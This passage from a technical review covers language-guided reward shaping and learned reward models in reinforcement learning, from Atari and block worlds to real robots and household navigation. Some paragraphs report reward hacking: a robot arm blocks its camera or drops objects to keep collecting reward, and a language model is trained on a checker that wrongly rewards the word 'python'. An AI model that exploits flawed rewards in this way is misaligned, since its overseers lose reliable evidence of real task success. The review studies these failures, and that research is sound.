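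- In the second, the agent presses the right buttons for 10 steps and then dies with a potential of 0.8. It never reaches the goal, but it keeps 0.99¹⁰ × 0.8 ≈ 0.72.

(Both totals omit the starting potential, which is the same in each.) The agent would do better by dying. If the final potential were zero, success would be worth 0.61 and death 0.

Setting the last shaping reward to zero only moves the problem back by one step, as Grześ (2017) explains in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, because the potential of the second-to-last state is then left over instead. The gap does not seem to have done much harm in LEARN's experiments, since none of the final policies was significantly worse than without language.

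Closing the gap by setting the final potential to zero also has a drawback. If the only reward is at the goal, every failed episode from the same start then has the same total reward, whether the agent got within a step of the goal or died at once. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) allows nonzero final potentials for this reason, which gives up the guarantee but may speed up learning.

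Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, found a similar trade-off in Montezuma's Revenge itself. They tested several ways of making a bonus for unfamiliar screens safe, including one that subtracts all the accumulated bonuses at the end of the episode. No agent trained with these methods outperformed an agent with the ordinary bonus, even though that bonus can encourage needless risks, such as staying close to the skulls. They then designed a method that adjusts the bonus only when it would change which action is best, and agents trained with this method outperformed the agent with the ordinary bonus.

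### Scoring what the camera sees

*PixL2R* (Goyal, Niekum and Mooney, 2020) replaced the action counts with images and moved from Atari to Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm presses buttons, turns taps and opens windows. The arm moves continuously, so there are no separate actions to count.

The researchers chose 13 tasks and created 100 arrangements of objects for each. They recorded one video of the robot completing the task in each arrangement and collected 520 descriptions from Mechanical Turk workers. They then trained a network to score how well a video matched a description.

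The training targets scaled with how much of the video had played. A complete video had a target of 1 with the right description and −1 with the wrong one. Halfway through, the targets were 0.5 and −0.5. This suits reward shaping, because the potential should rise as the robot makes progress. For the wrong descriptions, the researchers used the description of a different object in the same scene wherever possible. Otherwise the network could have learned to check only whether an object, such as a green button, was visible, and not whether the robot was pressing it.

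The researchers then trained new agents on three unfamiliar arrangements of each task. They analysed the 16 of these 39 cases in which Meta-World's hand-designed rewards worked significantly better than a reward for success alone. In those cases, PixL2R helped when they added it to the reward for success. It also helped when they added it to the hand-designed rewards, which suggests that those rewards had room for improvement. They tested several variants of PixL2R on top of the hand-designed rewards:

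| Rewards | Average successes |
|---|---|
| Hand-designed only | 79.4 |
| With PixL2R | 126.9 |
| With PixL2R, last image only | 133.5 |
| With PixL2R, ignoring word order | 138.3 |
| With PixL2R, ignoring image order | 78.4 |
| With PixL2R, one camera instead of three | 100.4 |
| With PixL2R, trained on "related" or "unrelated" instead of gradual scores | 102.0 |

The order of the images was essential because, without it, the network cannot tell whether the robot is moving towards the button or away from it. The last image alone was enough, because it shows how far the robot has got. The last two variants in the table were not significantly better than the hand-designed rewards.

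Word order made no useful difference because a few key words, such as "green" and "button", were enough to identify the task. It did matter in Breakout, where Kaplan and colleagues had used sentences such as "The ball is to the right of the paddle". Swapping "ball" and "paddle" reverses the meaning, so a network that ignored word order did barely better than one that ignored the screen. Networks that read the words in order had an error rate of about 4%.

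PixL2R's tests used new arrangements and descriptions, but the same 13 tasks as in training. The training data included videos of successful attempts at every task by robots trained with the hand-designed rewards, so some of the benefit may have come from the videos. A version that received a task number instead of a sentence would have helped to separate the effect of the videos from that of the language.

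Cao and colleagues tried using images again in Montezuma's Revenge. Their extension of LEARN samples 15 frames from each clip and encodes the descriptions with BERT, a pretrained language model. Its agents averaged about 1,760 successes over the 15 tasks, compared with about 1,500 for LEARN. Again, the ladder task accounts for about half of the difference, with roughly 14,000 successes compared with LEARN's 12,000.

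Surprisingly, the new network was less accurate than LEARN at matching clips with descriptions (67% compared with 82%). The two tests may not be comparable, however. Cao and colleagues created mismatches by taking a description from another part of the same recording, whereas some of LEARN's mismatches contained random action counts, which are probably easier to recognise. The researchers also used LEARN's published results as their baseline and reported no significance tests. Their results are therefore weak evidence that seeing the screen helped.

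### Narration in StarCraft II

In *A Narration-based Reward Shaping Approach using Grounded Natural Language Commands*, Waytowich, Barton and colleagues (2019) adapted Kaplan's method to a small task in the strategy game StarCraft II. They tested it against hand-coded bonuses for the same steps, a comparison missing from Kaplan's study.

The aim is to train as many marines as possible in a limited time. The agent must first build workers, collect resources, and construct supply depots and barracks, but the game rewards it only when it produces a marine. As in Kaplan's system, the agent works through an ordered list of commands, such as "Build a supply depot", and earns a bonus for completing each one. A command counts as complete when its embedding is close enough to that of the current game state. *Grounding Natural Language Commands to StarCraft II Game States* (2019), an earlier paper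 by the same group, had found that such embeddings form a distinct cluster for each command.

Agents without bonuses ended up making about 5 marines per game, while agents with either type of bonus made more than 30. The agent with hand-coded bonuses improved faster at first, but the agent with commands caught up after about 70 million of the 90 million training steps and then did slightly better. The agent with commands also received the embeddings of the command and the game state as extra inputs, which may explain its late advantage.

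Using language did not save the researchers any programming. They trained the embeddings on 150,000 pairs of commands and game states, which they labelled with the same hand-coded detectors that triggered the bonuses in the comparison. Anyone who had the detectors could have used them directly as a reward.

The agent could use commands with different wording. The researchers trained another agent with phrases that had not appeared in the embedding data. It produced about 25 to 30 marines per game, fewer than the agent trained with the original commands but far more than one trained without bonuses. One of the new phrases, "choose a worker unit", did not clearly match any single type of game state. The researchers picked the phrases themselves, so the test does not show how well the system would handle ordinary players' wording.

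### Agents that needed no instructions

Kaplan's best score of 3,500 was below the human average of 4,753. Go-Explore, which used no language, far exceeded both. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, argue that earlier agents failed because they lost track of promising places or could not get back to them. Go-Explore works as follows:

1. It keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, and groups similar ones by shrinking each frame to a coarse image.
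2. It picks a promising situation from the archive and restores the game to that exact point.
3. It takes random actions from there and adds anything new to the archive.
4. After many repetitions, a separate learner trains on the best recorded routes, with random disturbances added so that it does not simply memorise button presses.

The resulting agents scored 43,791 on average in Montezuma's Revenge. When the researchers grouped situations by the agent's position, room, level and keys instead of by coarse images, the average rose to 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million.

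The game therefore tested exploration more than language. An agent could master it without knowing what a key or a ladder is, if it could keep returning to the furthest places it had found. The written commands gave the agent the results of someone else's exploration. Kaplan's template-matching software supplied information similar to the facts about position and keys that raised Go-Explore's score about fortyfold.

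Instructions can still be useful. Go-Explore relied on saving and restoring the game, which is impossible for a robot in a real house, although Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that returns to earlier situations by playing. Training on the recorded routes also took a lot of computation. LEARN's agents had only 500,000 steps, and with so little practice, a hint about which buttons to press can make a large difference.

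Researchers still use Montezuma's Revenge to test whether language can reduce how much practice an agent needs. In *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* (2026), a system called AgentOWL gets suggested subgoals from a large language model. It learned to reach all 18 of the test's goals within a million steps, whereas three versions of DQN reached 13. It got the same result with a small language model that runs on a single consumer graphics card.

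## Can a reward model learn what an instruction means from examples of success?

In the Atari experiments, the game's score measured whether the agent had succeeded, and sentences only sped up learning. A household robot has no score, so someone has to supply a test for "the chair is in the blue room". MacGlashan's and Williams's systems built their tests from predicates that a programmer had written. From 2018, researchers tried to train neural networks to learn the whole test from images of completed commands.

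Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, call their method AGILE (Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples). They show why it is needed with the instruction "build an L-like shape from red blocks". The L can be anywhere and face any way, and there may be blue blocks around it. Writing a program that recognises every case is tedious, but a person can easily pick out pictures of a finished L.

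### Training the reward and the agent together

AGILE trains two networks at once. The policy takes an instruction c and a picture of the current state s and chooses an action. The reward model, or discriminator, takes the same inputs and returns D(c, s), its estimate of the probability that the state satisfies the instruction. Training repeats these steps:

1. The agent receives an instruction and acts for 30 steps.
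2. The software stores each state the agent passes through, together with the instruction.
3. The reward model trains on equal numbers of positive and negative examples. The positives are pictures of finished tasks from a fixed dataset, and the negatives are states that the agent reached.
4. The agent earns 1 for every step on which D is above 0.5 and 0 for every other step, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy.

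For an output D, the reward model's penalty is −log D if the example is positive and −log(1 − D) if it is negative. An output of 0.9 therefore gives a penalty of 0.11 for a positive example and 2.30 for a negative one.

The dataset contains only end states, so nobody has to demonstrate how to reach them. At first, the labels are nearly all correct, because an untrained agent rarely completes an instruction by accident.

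### Successes labelled as failures

AGILE labels everything the agent does as a failure, which becomes a problem when the agent improves. Each success becomes a false negative, a correct state that the reward model learns to reject.

With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the best estimate D for a state is p / (p + q), where p is the state's share of the positives and q is its share of the negatives. Suppose an instruction can be satisfied in ten equally common ways, so each makes up 10% of the positives. If an unskilled agent spends 1% of its time in one of these states, D is 0.1 / 0.11, or about 0.91, and the agent gets its reward. Once it has learned to spend 20% of its time there, D falls to 0.1 / 0.3, or about 0.33. The agent loses its reward even though the state is as correct as before, and it begins to unlearn the correct behavior.

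Bahdanau and colleagues rank the negatives by their current score and discard the top 75%, because these may be successes. To keep 128 negatives, the software draws 512. The proportion is plausible for this task, since an agent that finishes in eight steps and then stays put spends about three quarters of a 30-step episode in goal states. Performance stayed stable with 75% discarded. When the researchers discarded fewer, agents learned faster at first, but their performance began to decline after 100 to 200 million steps.

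Discarding the highest-scoring states can also remove near misses, such as a block one cell out of place, which the reward model needs to learn exactly where the block belongs. If the agent finds a wrong state that the model rewards, the rule may even keep the model from learning that the state is wrong.

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, treat the agent's states as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures, so they don't have to guess which states are successes. If half of the states are successes, the average penalty for labelling them all as failures is half the average penalty on successes plus half the average penalty on failures. The expert examples provide an estimate of the average penalty on successes, so the algorithm can subtract half of that estimate, leaving only the failures' share.

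They tested this without language on simulated robots. In a lifting task, an ordinary discriminator gradually stopped classifying new expert demonstrations as successes, while theirs continued to classify them all correctly. But someone has to choose the assumed share of successes, and the true share changes as the agent learns. *CounterAlign* (2026) uses the same technique for robot actions paired with substitute instructions, because some of the actions still match their substitute instructions.

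### Results in a block world

The test environment was a 5 by 5 grid with blocks in three shapes and three colours. The agent could walk around, pick up a block and put it down elsewhere. A small grammar generated 990 instructions, such as one meaning "put a red circle north of a blue square". The researchers counted only the cell directly above the square as north of it, and the reward model had to learn this from the examples.

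AGILE's agents succeeded in 99.5% of episodes. The best agents trained with the true reward reached 99.9%, but only when they were also trained to predict rewards. Without that extra training, agents with the true reward learned more slowly than AGILE's.

The best result took 130,000 examples, or about 131 per instruction. With 8,000 examples, agents reached about 60%. Williams's parser had needed far fewer examples, but it started with a ready-made test for "blue", while AGILE had to learn what blue looks like.

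Agents did equally well on 99 instructions that the researchers had left out of training, whereas DRAGGN had mostly failed on unseen goals. AGILE probably succeeded partly because its default network has a separate module for each word and connects the modules according to the grammar, so a new instruction is a new arrangement of familiar parts. Many of the unseen instructions probably also had an equivalent in the training data, because "A is east of B" and "B is west of A" describe the same goal. A more general network, which read instructions as plain sequences of symbols, reached 97.5% when it trained on all the instructions.

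In another task, the agent had to arrange blocks into shapes such as a circle or a snake. The researchers deliberately wrote no reward function for it. The 36 instructions have about 390 million correct end states, and the reward model trained on 100,000 of them. The researchers trained ten agents and picked the one that scored best according to its own reward model. They judged 200 of its episodes by eye and found that it built the right shape in 58% of them.

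That average combines 92% success with four blocks and 24% with eight. In the eight-block episodes, four of the blocks were the wrong colour and got in the way. The agent tended to build towards the right shape and then get stuck, which suggests that the failures came more from the policy than from the reward model. This is hard to confirm without a true reward to compare against.

### When red squares stopped moving

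A reward model should remain useful when the agent has to carry out an instruction in a new way. To test this, Bahdanau and colleagues made red squares immovable after training. An agent that used to carry the red square to the blue circle now had to carry the circle to the square. On instructions that mentioned a red square, the agent's success rate fell from 98% to 52%.

The researchers then froze the reward model and used it to train the policy further, and success rose to 69.3%. The reward model still worked because a picture of the two blocks side by side looks the same whichever block moved, so the agent could practise without new examples.

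The recovery was only partial, though. A few tasks had become impossible, which explains a little of the shortfall. Retraining another copy of the policy with the true reward would have shown how much of the rest came from errors in the reward model.

### Can wrong rewards help?

AGILE's agents learned faster than agents that had the true reward and no extra training task. Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that the reward model's early mistakes acted as a curriculum, a sequence of tasks that starts with easy ones. During the first 20 million steps, the model's false positive rate was 20 to 50%, depending on how many negatives they discarded, while its false negative rate stayed below 3%. If many of the false positives were near misses, the agent could first earn rewards for roughly the right arrangement, then only for the exact one as the model became stricter.

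This remains a hypothesis, because the researchers did not give the same early errors to an agent with the true reward. *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (Vastola, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical study, makes it more plausible. In the study, an agent chooses a number and is rewarded for landing near a target. A curriculum hardly matters when the reward gives useful feedback at any distance, but when the reward is almost zero except near the target, learning time grows exponentially with the starting distance. If the agent must end within a tenth of a target width, the study's formula implies that learning takes about 46 times as long from four widths away as from two. A reward model that accepts near misses makes the target wider, so the agent starts fewer widths away.

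This helps only if the model mistakenly rewards states on the way to the goal and later stops doing so. Suppose an agent can reach a near miss by step 4 of a 30-step episode and the real goal by step 10. If the model gives a reward of 1 per step at either, staying at the near miss gives a total of 27 and staying at the goal gives 21. The agent has no reason to go on to the goal until the model stops rewarding the near miss.

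AGILE can correct such an error because it adds the near miss to its negative examples, but a reward model trained once on a fixed dataset cannot. Xu and Denil found that a robot arm trained with such a model could drop an object and keep collecting rewards, because its gripper was out of the camera's view. In a stacking task, the arm learned to block the camera.

Even random false positives can impair learning. In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) flipped rewards at random while a simulated arm learned to reach a point. The arm still learned when a large share of its successes went unrewarded, but its performance dropped sharply as more failures were rewarded. Failures are far more common than successes in a task like this. If 1% of states are successes, withholding the reward from 10% of them leaves every remaining reward correct, but rewarding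 10% of the failures produces about ten wrong rewards for each right one.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of automatic rewards for language models and concluded that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. Random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to trigger may ruin it. In one experiment, training with a checker that wrongly rewarded the word "python" reduced correct answers from 85.6% to 0.6%. One defence is a stricter threshold for success, which gives fewer false positives but risks more false negatives. AGILE gives a reward when D is above 0.5, whereas *VLAW* (2026) counts a robot's attempt as a success only when its score is above 0.8.

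### Learning from people who talk while they work

Grid pictures are easy to generate, but someone has to collect and describe examples from the real world. For *Reward Learning from Narrated Demonstrations* (2018), Tung, Harley and Fragkiadaki asked people to wear a camera and a microphone and describe what they were doing, as in "I am placing the cup on the opening of the bottle". Speech recognition software transcribed the narration, and the researchers split the video wherever the sentence changed.

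The last frames of each clip served as positives and the first frames as negatives. Both show the same cup and bottle, so the network can tell them apart only by how the objects are arranged. Because the negatives come from before the task was done, they also avoid AGILE's problem, where an improving agent's successes end up among the negatives.

The system used an existing detector to find the objects named in the sentence. A second part scored their spatial relation from their positions and sizes in the image. Before training on the narrated videos, this part was 51% accurate on simulated images of four relations ("in", "behind", "left" and "right"), where guessing would give 50%. Training on 14 videos raised its accuracy to 92%, but accuracy stayed at 50% when random images replaced the early frames as negatives.

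They then trained a simulated robot arm to put objects into containers. A reward for success alone was too sparse for tasks of more than two moves, even when the reward was always correct. So they generated many possible placements in the simulator, chose the one their reward model scored highest, and added a reward for getting closer to it.

| Input to the policy | Reward | Success, familiar objects | Success, new objects |
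|---|---|---|---|
| Positions of the objects | True | 96% | 78% |
| Positions of the objects | Learned | 88% | 50% |
| Camera image | True | 71% | 27% |
| Camera image | Learned | 71% | 40% |

The learned reward was 95% accurate on a test with equal numbers of successes and failures, yet it reduced the better policy's success on new objects by 28 percentage points. A reward model can therefore score well on a balanced test and still make errors that matter in training. The weaker policy did no worse with the learned reward, probably because its main difficulty was interpreting the image.

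### Teaching a real robot from old recordings

AGILE's agents practised for hundreds of millions of steps, which a physical robot cannot do. Nair, Mitchell and colleagues instead used existing recordings in *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation* (2021). Their method, LOReL (Language-conditioned Offline Reward Learning), used 3,000 episodes from a robot arm that had been learning other skills at a desk with drawers. Much of the arm's behaviour was close to random.

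Mechanical Turk workers watched the videos and wrote commands describing what the robot had done. If it tried to pick up a marker and missed, they were to write something like "Reach to the marker", so a failed attempt at one task became an example of another. The workers wrote 6,000 descriptions, of which about 1,600 were left after the researchers removed episodes in which the robot did nothing recognisable.

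LOReL's reward model compares the image from the start of an episode with the current one and estimates whether the change satisfies the command. The researchers used two kinds of negatives:

- A pair of images from an episode with a different description teaches the model to pay attention to the words.
- The correct pair in reverse order teaches it the direction of change. An opening drawer becomes a closing one.

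Some of the negatives are wrong here too, because the method treats the two most common descriptions, "open the left drawer" and "open left drawer", as different commands. But the recordings never change, so the share of such errors does not grow as the robot improves.

To choose its actions, the robot uses another network to predict the images that would follow from many possible action sequences. It scores the predictions with the reward model, generates new sequences similar to the best ones, and repeats this before it moves.

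The real robot succeeded in 66% of 50 trials: 90% for opening the left drawer, 40% for the right drawer, 50% for moving a stapler, 70% for reaching a marker and 80% for reaching a cabinet. The criteria were lenient. A drawer started slightly open and had to move only an inch, and any movement of the stapler counted. Without the reversed pairs, the average fell to 36%. Success on the two reaching tasks did not fall, but the robot never opened the right drawer or moved the stapler. Leaving in the episodes without recognisable behaviour reduced the average to 26%.

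### What the pretrained encoder added

LOReL passed each command through DistilBERT, a pretrained language model, so it did not have to learn English from 1,600 episodes. DistilBERT turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers, and commands with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers. A reward model that has learned "close drawer" therefore has a good chance of judging "shut drawer" correctly.

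Nair and colleagues measured the benefit in a simulation with a drawer, a tap and two mugs. They trained on 50,000 episodes of random movement, which software had labelled with template language. They compared LOReL with a version whose language network learned only from these labels:

| Commands | With pretrained encoder | Without |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 56% | 40% |
| New verb | 51% | 33% |
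| New noun | 51% | 39% |
| New verb and noun | 47% | 17% |
| Rephrased by volunteers | 46% | 21% |

The encoder helped even with familiar commands, but it helped most when several words changed. Nine volunteers wrote the rephrasings, including "Spin nozzle left" for "turn faucet left". The reward model had not been trained on any sentences written by people, yet success fell by only 10 points. The encoder had learned which words are similar during pretraining, so the robot data only had to connect words with images. Researchers still use the simulation as a benchmark, for example in *Dual-Process Atomic Skill Learning* (2026).

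Two images cannot show whether a robot followed a command such as "move in a circle slowly", so Nair and colleagues suggested using whole videos. Later systems do this and create examples of failure in similar ways. For example, *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) pairs videos with the wrong instructions and cuts successful videos short. In its simulated tests, robots learned faster from a model that scored progress on five levels than from one that judged only success or failure.

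Recognising success in an unfamiliar place is still difficult. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained a much larger model on about 52,600 episodes to judge from ten frames whether an attempt succeeded. Averaged over successes and failures, its accuracy was 95.2% on new recordings from a familiar robot setup but 78.2% on recordings from labs and robots outside its robot training data.

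## Do learned rewards transfer to new places better than learned policies?

A household robot has to work in houses its designers have never seen. Fu and colleagues expected a learned reward to transfer to new houses better than a learned policy, because the goal of "go to the fruit bowl" is the same in every house, even though the route differs. They tested this in 2019 with a method called language-conditioned reward learning (LC-RL).

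LC-RL infers rewards from demonstrations, as MacGlashan's system did. MacGlashan's system only had to choose among templates built from hand-written tests, but LC-RL's reward is a neural network that takes images and a sentence as input, so LC-RL needs a rule for adjusting the network's weights to fit the demonstrations.

### From demonstrations to a gradient

Inferring a reward from behaviour is ambiguous. If the reward is zero everywhere, all behaviour is equally good, so this reward is consistent with any demonstration. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolved the ambiguity by assuming that the probability of a whole path grows exponentially with its total reward:

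P(τ) = exp(r(τ)) / Z

Here τ is a path, r(τ) is its total reward, and Z is the sum of exp(r(τ)) over all possible paths. Paths with equal rewards are equally probable, and a path whose reward is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. "Maximum entropy" means the model adds no preferences beyond those needed to match the demonstrations.

MacGlashan's formula applied the exponential to single actions instead. Suppose three equally good paths lead to a goal, and two of them share their first step. A formula for single actions gives each of the two possible first steps a probability of 50%, so the paths that share a step get 25% each and the third gets 50%. Ziebart's formula gives each path a probability of one third. The difference was small in a test on taxi trips around Pittsburgh, where routes predicted with Ziebart's formula matched 78.8% of the distance driven, compared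 with 77.3% for a model based on single actions.

To fit the reward, the algorithm raises the log-probability of the demonstrated paths. For one path this is

log P(τ) = r(τ) − log Z

When the network's weights change slightly, log Z changes by the average change in r over all paths, weighted by their probabilities:

∇ log Z = Σ P(τ′) ∇r(τ′)

The gradient is therefore the average of ∇r over the demonstrations minus its average over the paths that the model expects. A path's reward is the sum of the rewards for its steps, so grouping the steps by state and action gives

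gradient = Σ [ρ_D(s, a) − ρ_θ(s, a)] ∇r(s, a)

Here ρ_D is how often the demonstrators take action a in state s, and ρ_θ is how often the best policy under the current reward does so. (This "best" policy is partly random, because the model gives every path some probability. Later visits count for less because of discounting.)

Suppose the command is "go to the kitchen", a hall leads to a kitchen and a bathroom, and both rooms start with a reward of 0. The model's expected visits are split evenly between the rooms, but the demonstrators always go to the kitchen. The demonstrated share minus the expected share is +0.5 for the kitchen and −0.5 for the bathroom. If the update adds these differences to the rewards, the expected share for the kitchen rises to 0.73, and the next difference is 0.27. The updates shrink as the expected visits approach the demonstrated ones.

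This derivation assumes that actions have predictable effects. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) covers the case where effects are random. Ziebart's rewards were weighted sums of features. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) replaced the weighted sum with a neural network, using the difference in visits as the error signal for training. LC-RL added the sentence as an input and shared one network across many houses.

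### Training with a map, working without one

LC-RL repeats these steps:

1. It picks a task at random, with its house, command and ten demonstrations.
2. The network assigns a reward to every state and action in the house.
3. Q-iteration applies the Bellman equation repeatedly until the action values settle, which gives the best policy for these rewards.
4. The software follows this policy forward from the start and calculates how often it visits each state.
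5. It compares these visits with the demonstrations and adjusts the network's weights.

The third and fourth steps require the transition probabilities, which here amount to a floor plan and the rules for moving objects. Without them, the robot would have to solve a reinforcement learning problem by trial and error before every update.

The network itself doesn't need the floor plan, because it computes rewards from what the robot sees rather than from the robot's coordinates. The robot can therefore use those rewards to practise in an unmapped house with ordinary reinforcement learning. Fu and colleagues compare this to training a robot in a laboratory and using it elsewhere.

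### Results in unseen houses

The dataset contained 1,413 tasks in 76 simulated house layouts. In 697 tasks the agent had to go somewhere, and in the other 716 it had to move an object. A small grammar generated commands such as "go to X" and "move X to Y". The researchers left out step-by-step directions because these would have removed the need to plan. An exact planner produced the demonstrations, so they contained none of the mistakes people make.

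Recognising objects was also easier than for a real robot. The robot had four small images, one for each compass direction, with every pixel labelled as something such as "bed" or "cup". The network had to connect the word "bed" with the right label, but not recognise a bed by its appearance. For each visual feature, it kept only the strongest response anywhere in an image, so a cup counted wherever it appeared. When an ordinary network layer replaced this step, success on new tasks in familiar houses fell from 49.7% to 38.4%.

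The researchers trained on 1,004 tasks and tested on 236 new tasks in the same houses and 173 in new houses. They compared LC-RL with four other methods:

- Policy cloning trained a similar network to copy the best actions directly.
- AGILE trained its reward model alongside an agent that learned by trial and error.
- The exact adversarial method trained a discriminator to tell demonstrations from the agent's behaviour, but used the floor plan to compute the agent's policy.
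- Reward regression learned from the true reward values, which would not be available in practice.

| Method | Training tasks | New tasks, same houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy cloning | 40.3% | 19.6% | 8.5% |
| AGILE | 18.0% | 16.8% | 15.1% |
| Exact adversarial method | 66.9% | 49.8% | 28.3% |
| LC-RL | 66.9% | 51.9% | 36.4% |
| Reward regression | 86.1% | 74.1% | 65.7% |

LC-RL and the exact adversarial method did equally well on the training tasks, but LC-RL did better in new houses by 8 percentage points, or only about 14 of the 173 tasks. Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to the discriminator, which does not have to match the true reward. Once the agent behaves exactly like the demonstrators, the discriminator can no longer tell them apart, so its best estimate is 0.5 in every state they visit, including the goal.

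The comparison with cloning is not entirely fair. LC-RL reached 36.4% by using Q-iteration to plan each route with a complete model of the new house, which the cloned policy did not have. A fairer test would give the model to both methods or to neither. Cloning also failed on most of its training tasks, so poor transfer does not fully explain its failures in new houses.

### When the robot has to find the route itself

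Fu and colleagues ran part of that test by replacing the exact planner with a deep Q-network (DQN), which had to learn each task by trial and error. A DQN that explores at random almost never completes one of these tasks. The researchers therefore also tried a shaping reward whose potential was the optimal value function, although calculating it again requires a model of the house. These are the success rates in new houses:

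| How the robot finds its policy | LC-RL reward | Regressed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | 36.4% | 65.7% |
| DQN with shaping | 14.9% | 57.5% |
| DQN alone | 8.0% | 9.2% |

Without help, the robot trained on LC-RL's reward did no better than the cloned policy, which succeeded 8.5% of the time with no practice in the house. This result removes most of the practical advantage that Fu and colleagues claimed for rewards.

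Poor exploration was only part of the problem. Shaping raised success with the regressed reward to 57.5%, close to the exact planner's result, but success with LC-RL's reward reached only 14.9%. LC-RL with shaping also reached only 12.9% on the training tasks, so the problem wasn't specific to new houses. A DQN mostly could not use the reward LC-RL had learned, although an exact planner could.

Fu and colleagues suggest that LC-RL's rewards are noisier than the regressed ones. Suppose the reward is 10 at the goal, 15 steps away, and the network mistakenly gives 0.1 for every step spent beside a window. With γ = 0.99, the goal is worth about 8.7 at the start, while standing at the window for all 30 steps of an episode is worth about 2.6. An exact planner compares the two and goes to the goal. A DQN that has never reached the goal has received only the window reward, so it learns to stay there.

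The gradient helps explain why such errors remain. If neither the demonstrators nor the best policy visits the window, both visit counts are close to zero, so training barely corrects the reward there. But a robot that explores at random spends much of its time in such places.

Some errors affected the goal itself. When the command was to move an object, the learned reward often rewarded the robot for reaching the destination even if it hadn't put the object down. Every successful demonstration includes both the arrival and the put-down, so a reward for arriving explains most of the demonstrated behaviour. The reward network also had no direct signal of whether the robot was holding something. The missing signal cannot be the whole explanation, because the same network completed 70.6% of the moving tasks in new houses when it learned from true rewards, compared with 32.1% with LC-RL.

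Fu and colleagues blame this error for the lower success on moving tasks. In new houses, LC-RL completed 32.1% of moving tasks and 39.4% of navigation tasks. But on new tasks in familiar houses, it completed more of the moving tasks (56.7%) than the navigation tasks (47.8%), so other errors must have mattered too. For example, some houses had two beds, and the robot could not ask which one the command meant.

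### Written directions in real buildings

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals* (Zhou and Small, 2021) replaced the template commands with instructions written by people and did not use the exact planner. The experiments used Room-to-Room, a dataset of 7,189 routes through 90 real buildings photographed from many viewpoints. Mechanical Turk workers wrote three descriptions of each route, averaging 29 words each. The agent moves from one viewpoint to the next and succeeds if it stops within 3 metres of the goal.

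Unlike Fu's instructions, these describe part of the route as well as the goal, as in "Head indoors and take the hallway to the living room." The agent therefore has less planning to do, and a reward has less of the advantage that Fu and colleagues described.

Zhou and Small trained a policy and a reward together, using adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. The discriminator has a particular form:

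D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s, ℓ))

Here π is the policy's probability of taking action a under instruction ℓ, and f is a learned reward plus the discounted change in a learned potential. When the agent has learned to match the demonstrations, D is 0.5, so exp(f) equals π. If the agent then takes one action with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2, f is −0.22 for the first and −1.61 for the second, whereas an ordinary discriminator would output 0.5 for both.

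They also trained a generator that takes a route and writes an instruction for it. It includes a random element, so it can describe the same route in different ways. The system used it for three purposes:

- It wrote two extra instructions for every demonstrated route.
- It described the routes that the agent had actually taken. The discriminator then treated each pair of route and description as a success, a technique called hindsight relabelling.
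- It supplied new instructions for the agent to practise.

The generator could also mislead the discriminator. Hindsight relabelling alone lowered success in familiar buildings from 44.9% to 42.7%, because generated instructions then appeared only among the positive examples and the discriminator learned to give them high rewards whatever the agent did. Adding generated instructions to the demonstrations put them among both the positives and the negatives, and success rose to 50.4%. Combining all three uses of the generator gave 53.0%.

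| Method | Familiar buildings | New buildings |
|---|---|---|
| AGILE | 23.1% | 25.3% |
| LC-RL without the exact planner | 35.9% | 21.6% |
| Policy cloning | 44.5% | 30.0% |
| Adversarial IRL, no generator | 44.9% | 30.8% |
| Adversarial IRL with generator | 53.0% | 35.7% |
| The same, after practice in the new buildings | – | 49.1% |

Policy cloning did better here than LC-RL, the reverse of Fu's result. However, Zhou and Small tested a modified LC-RL, replacing Fu's exact planner with adversarial training because exact planning was impractical at this scale. Their own method without the generator differed from this version of LC-RL mainly in how it selected relevant words from the instruction. It did barely better than cloning, so learning a reward helped little by itself.

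Practice in the new buildings made the largest difference. The researchers first trained a policy, without instructions, to move in ways typical of the demonstrations. It produced 15,000 routes through the new buildings, and the generator described them. The agent then trained for another million steps, using these pairs of routes and descriptions as demonstrations, with no human instructions or demonstrations from those buildings. When the routes were random instead, the agent reached only 34.7%, slightly less than without practice.

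A learned reward makes this kind of practice possible, but the experiment does not show that it is necessary. A cloned policy could also have trained on the 15,000 generated pairs, but the published comparisons do not test this. The agent also kept adjusting its reward in the new buildings, so the gain does not measure how well the original reward transferred.

### Policies that need no practice

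An owner may not accept a robot that needs thousands of practice attempts in every new kitchen. A policy that works in a new kitchen without more training would avoid this, and since 2025 robotics researchers have come much closer to building one. They use vision-language-action models, which are policies that turn camera images and a sentence into movements. These models usually start from a network pretrained on images and text from the web.

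*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes such a policy from the company Physical Intelligence. The policy learned from about 400 hours of mobile robot recordings in about 100 homes, plus much more data from other robots and the web. In three homes outside its training data, it put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket.

The researchers also varied the number of training locations, and with 104 the policy did about as well in unfamiliar mock homes as a version trained on those homes. Without the data from other sources, the policy did significantly worse, even when its training included the test homes. Fu's cloned policy learned from 1,004 tasks alone, so its 8.5% is weak evidence about what policies can do with more data.

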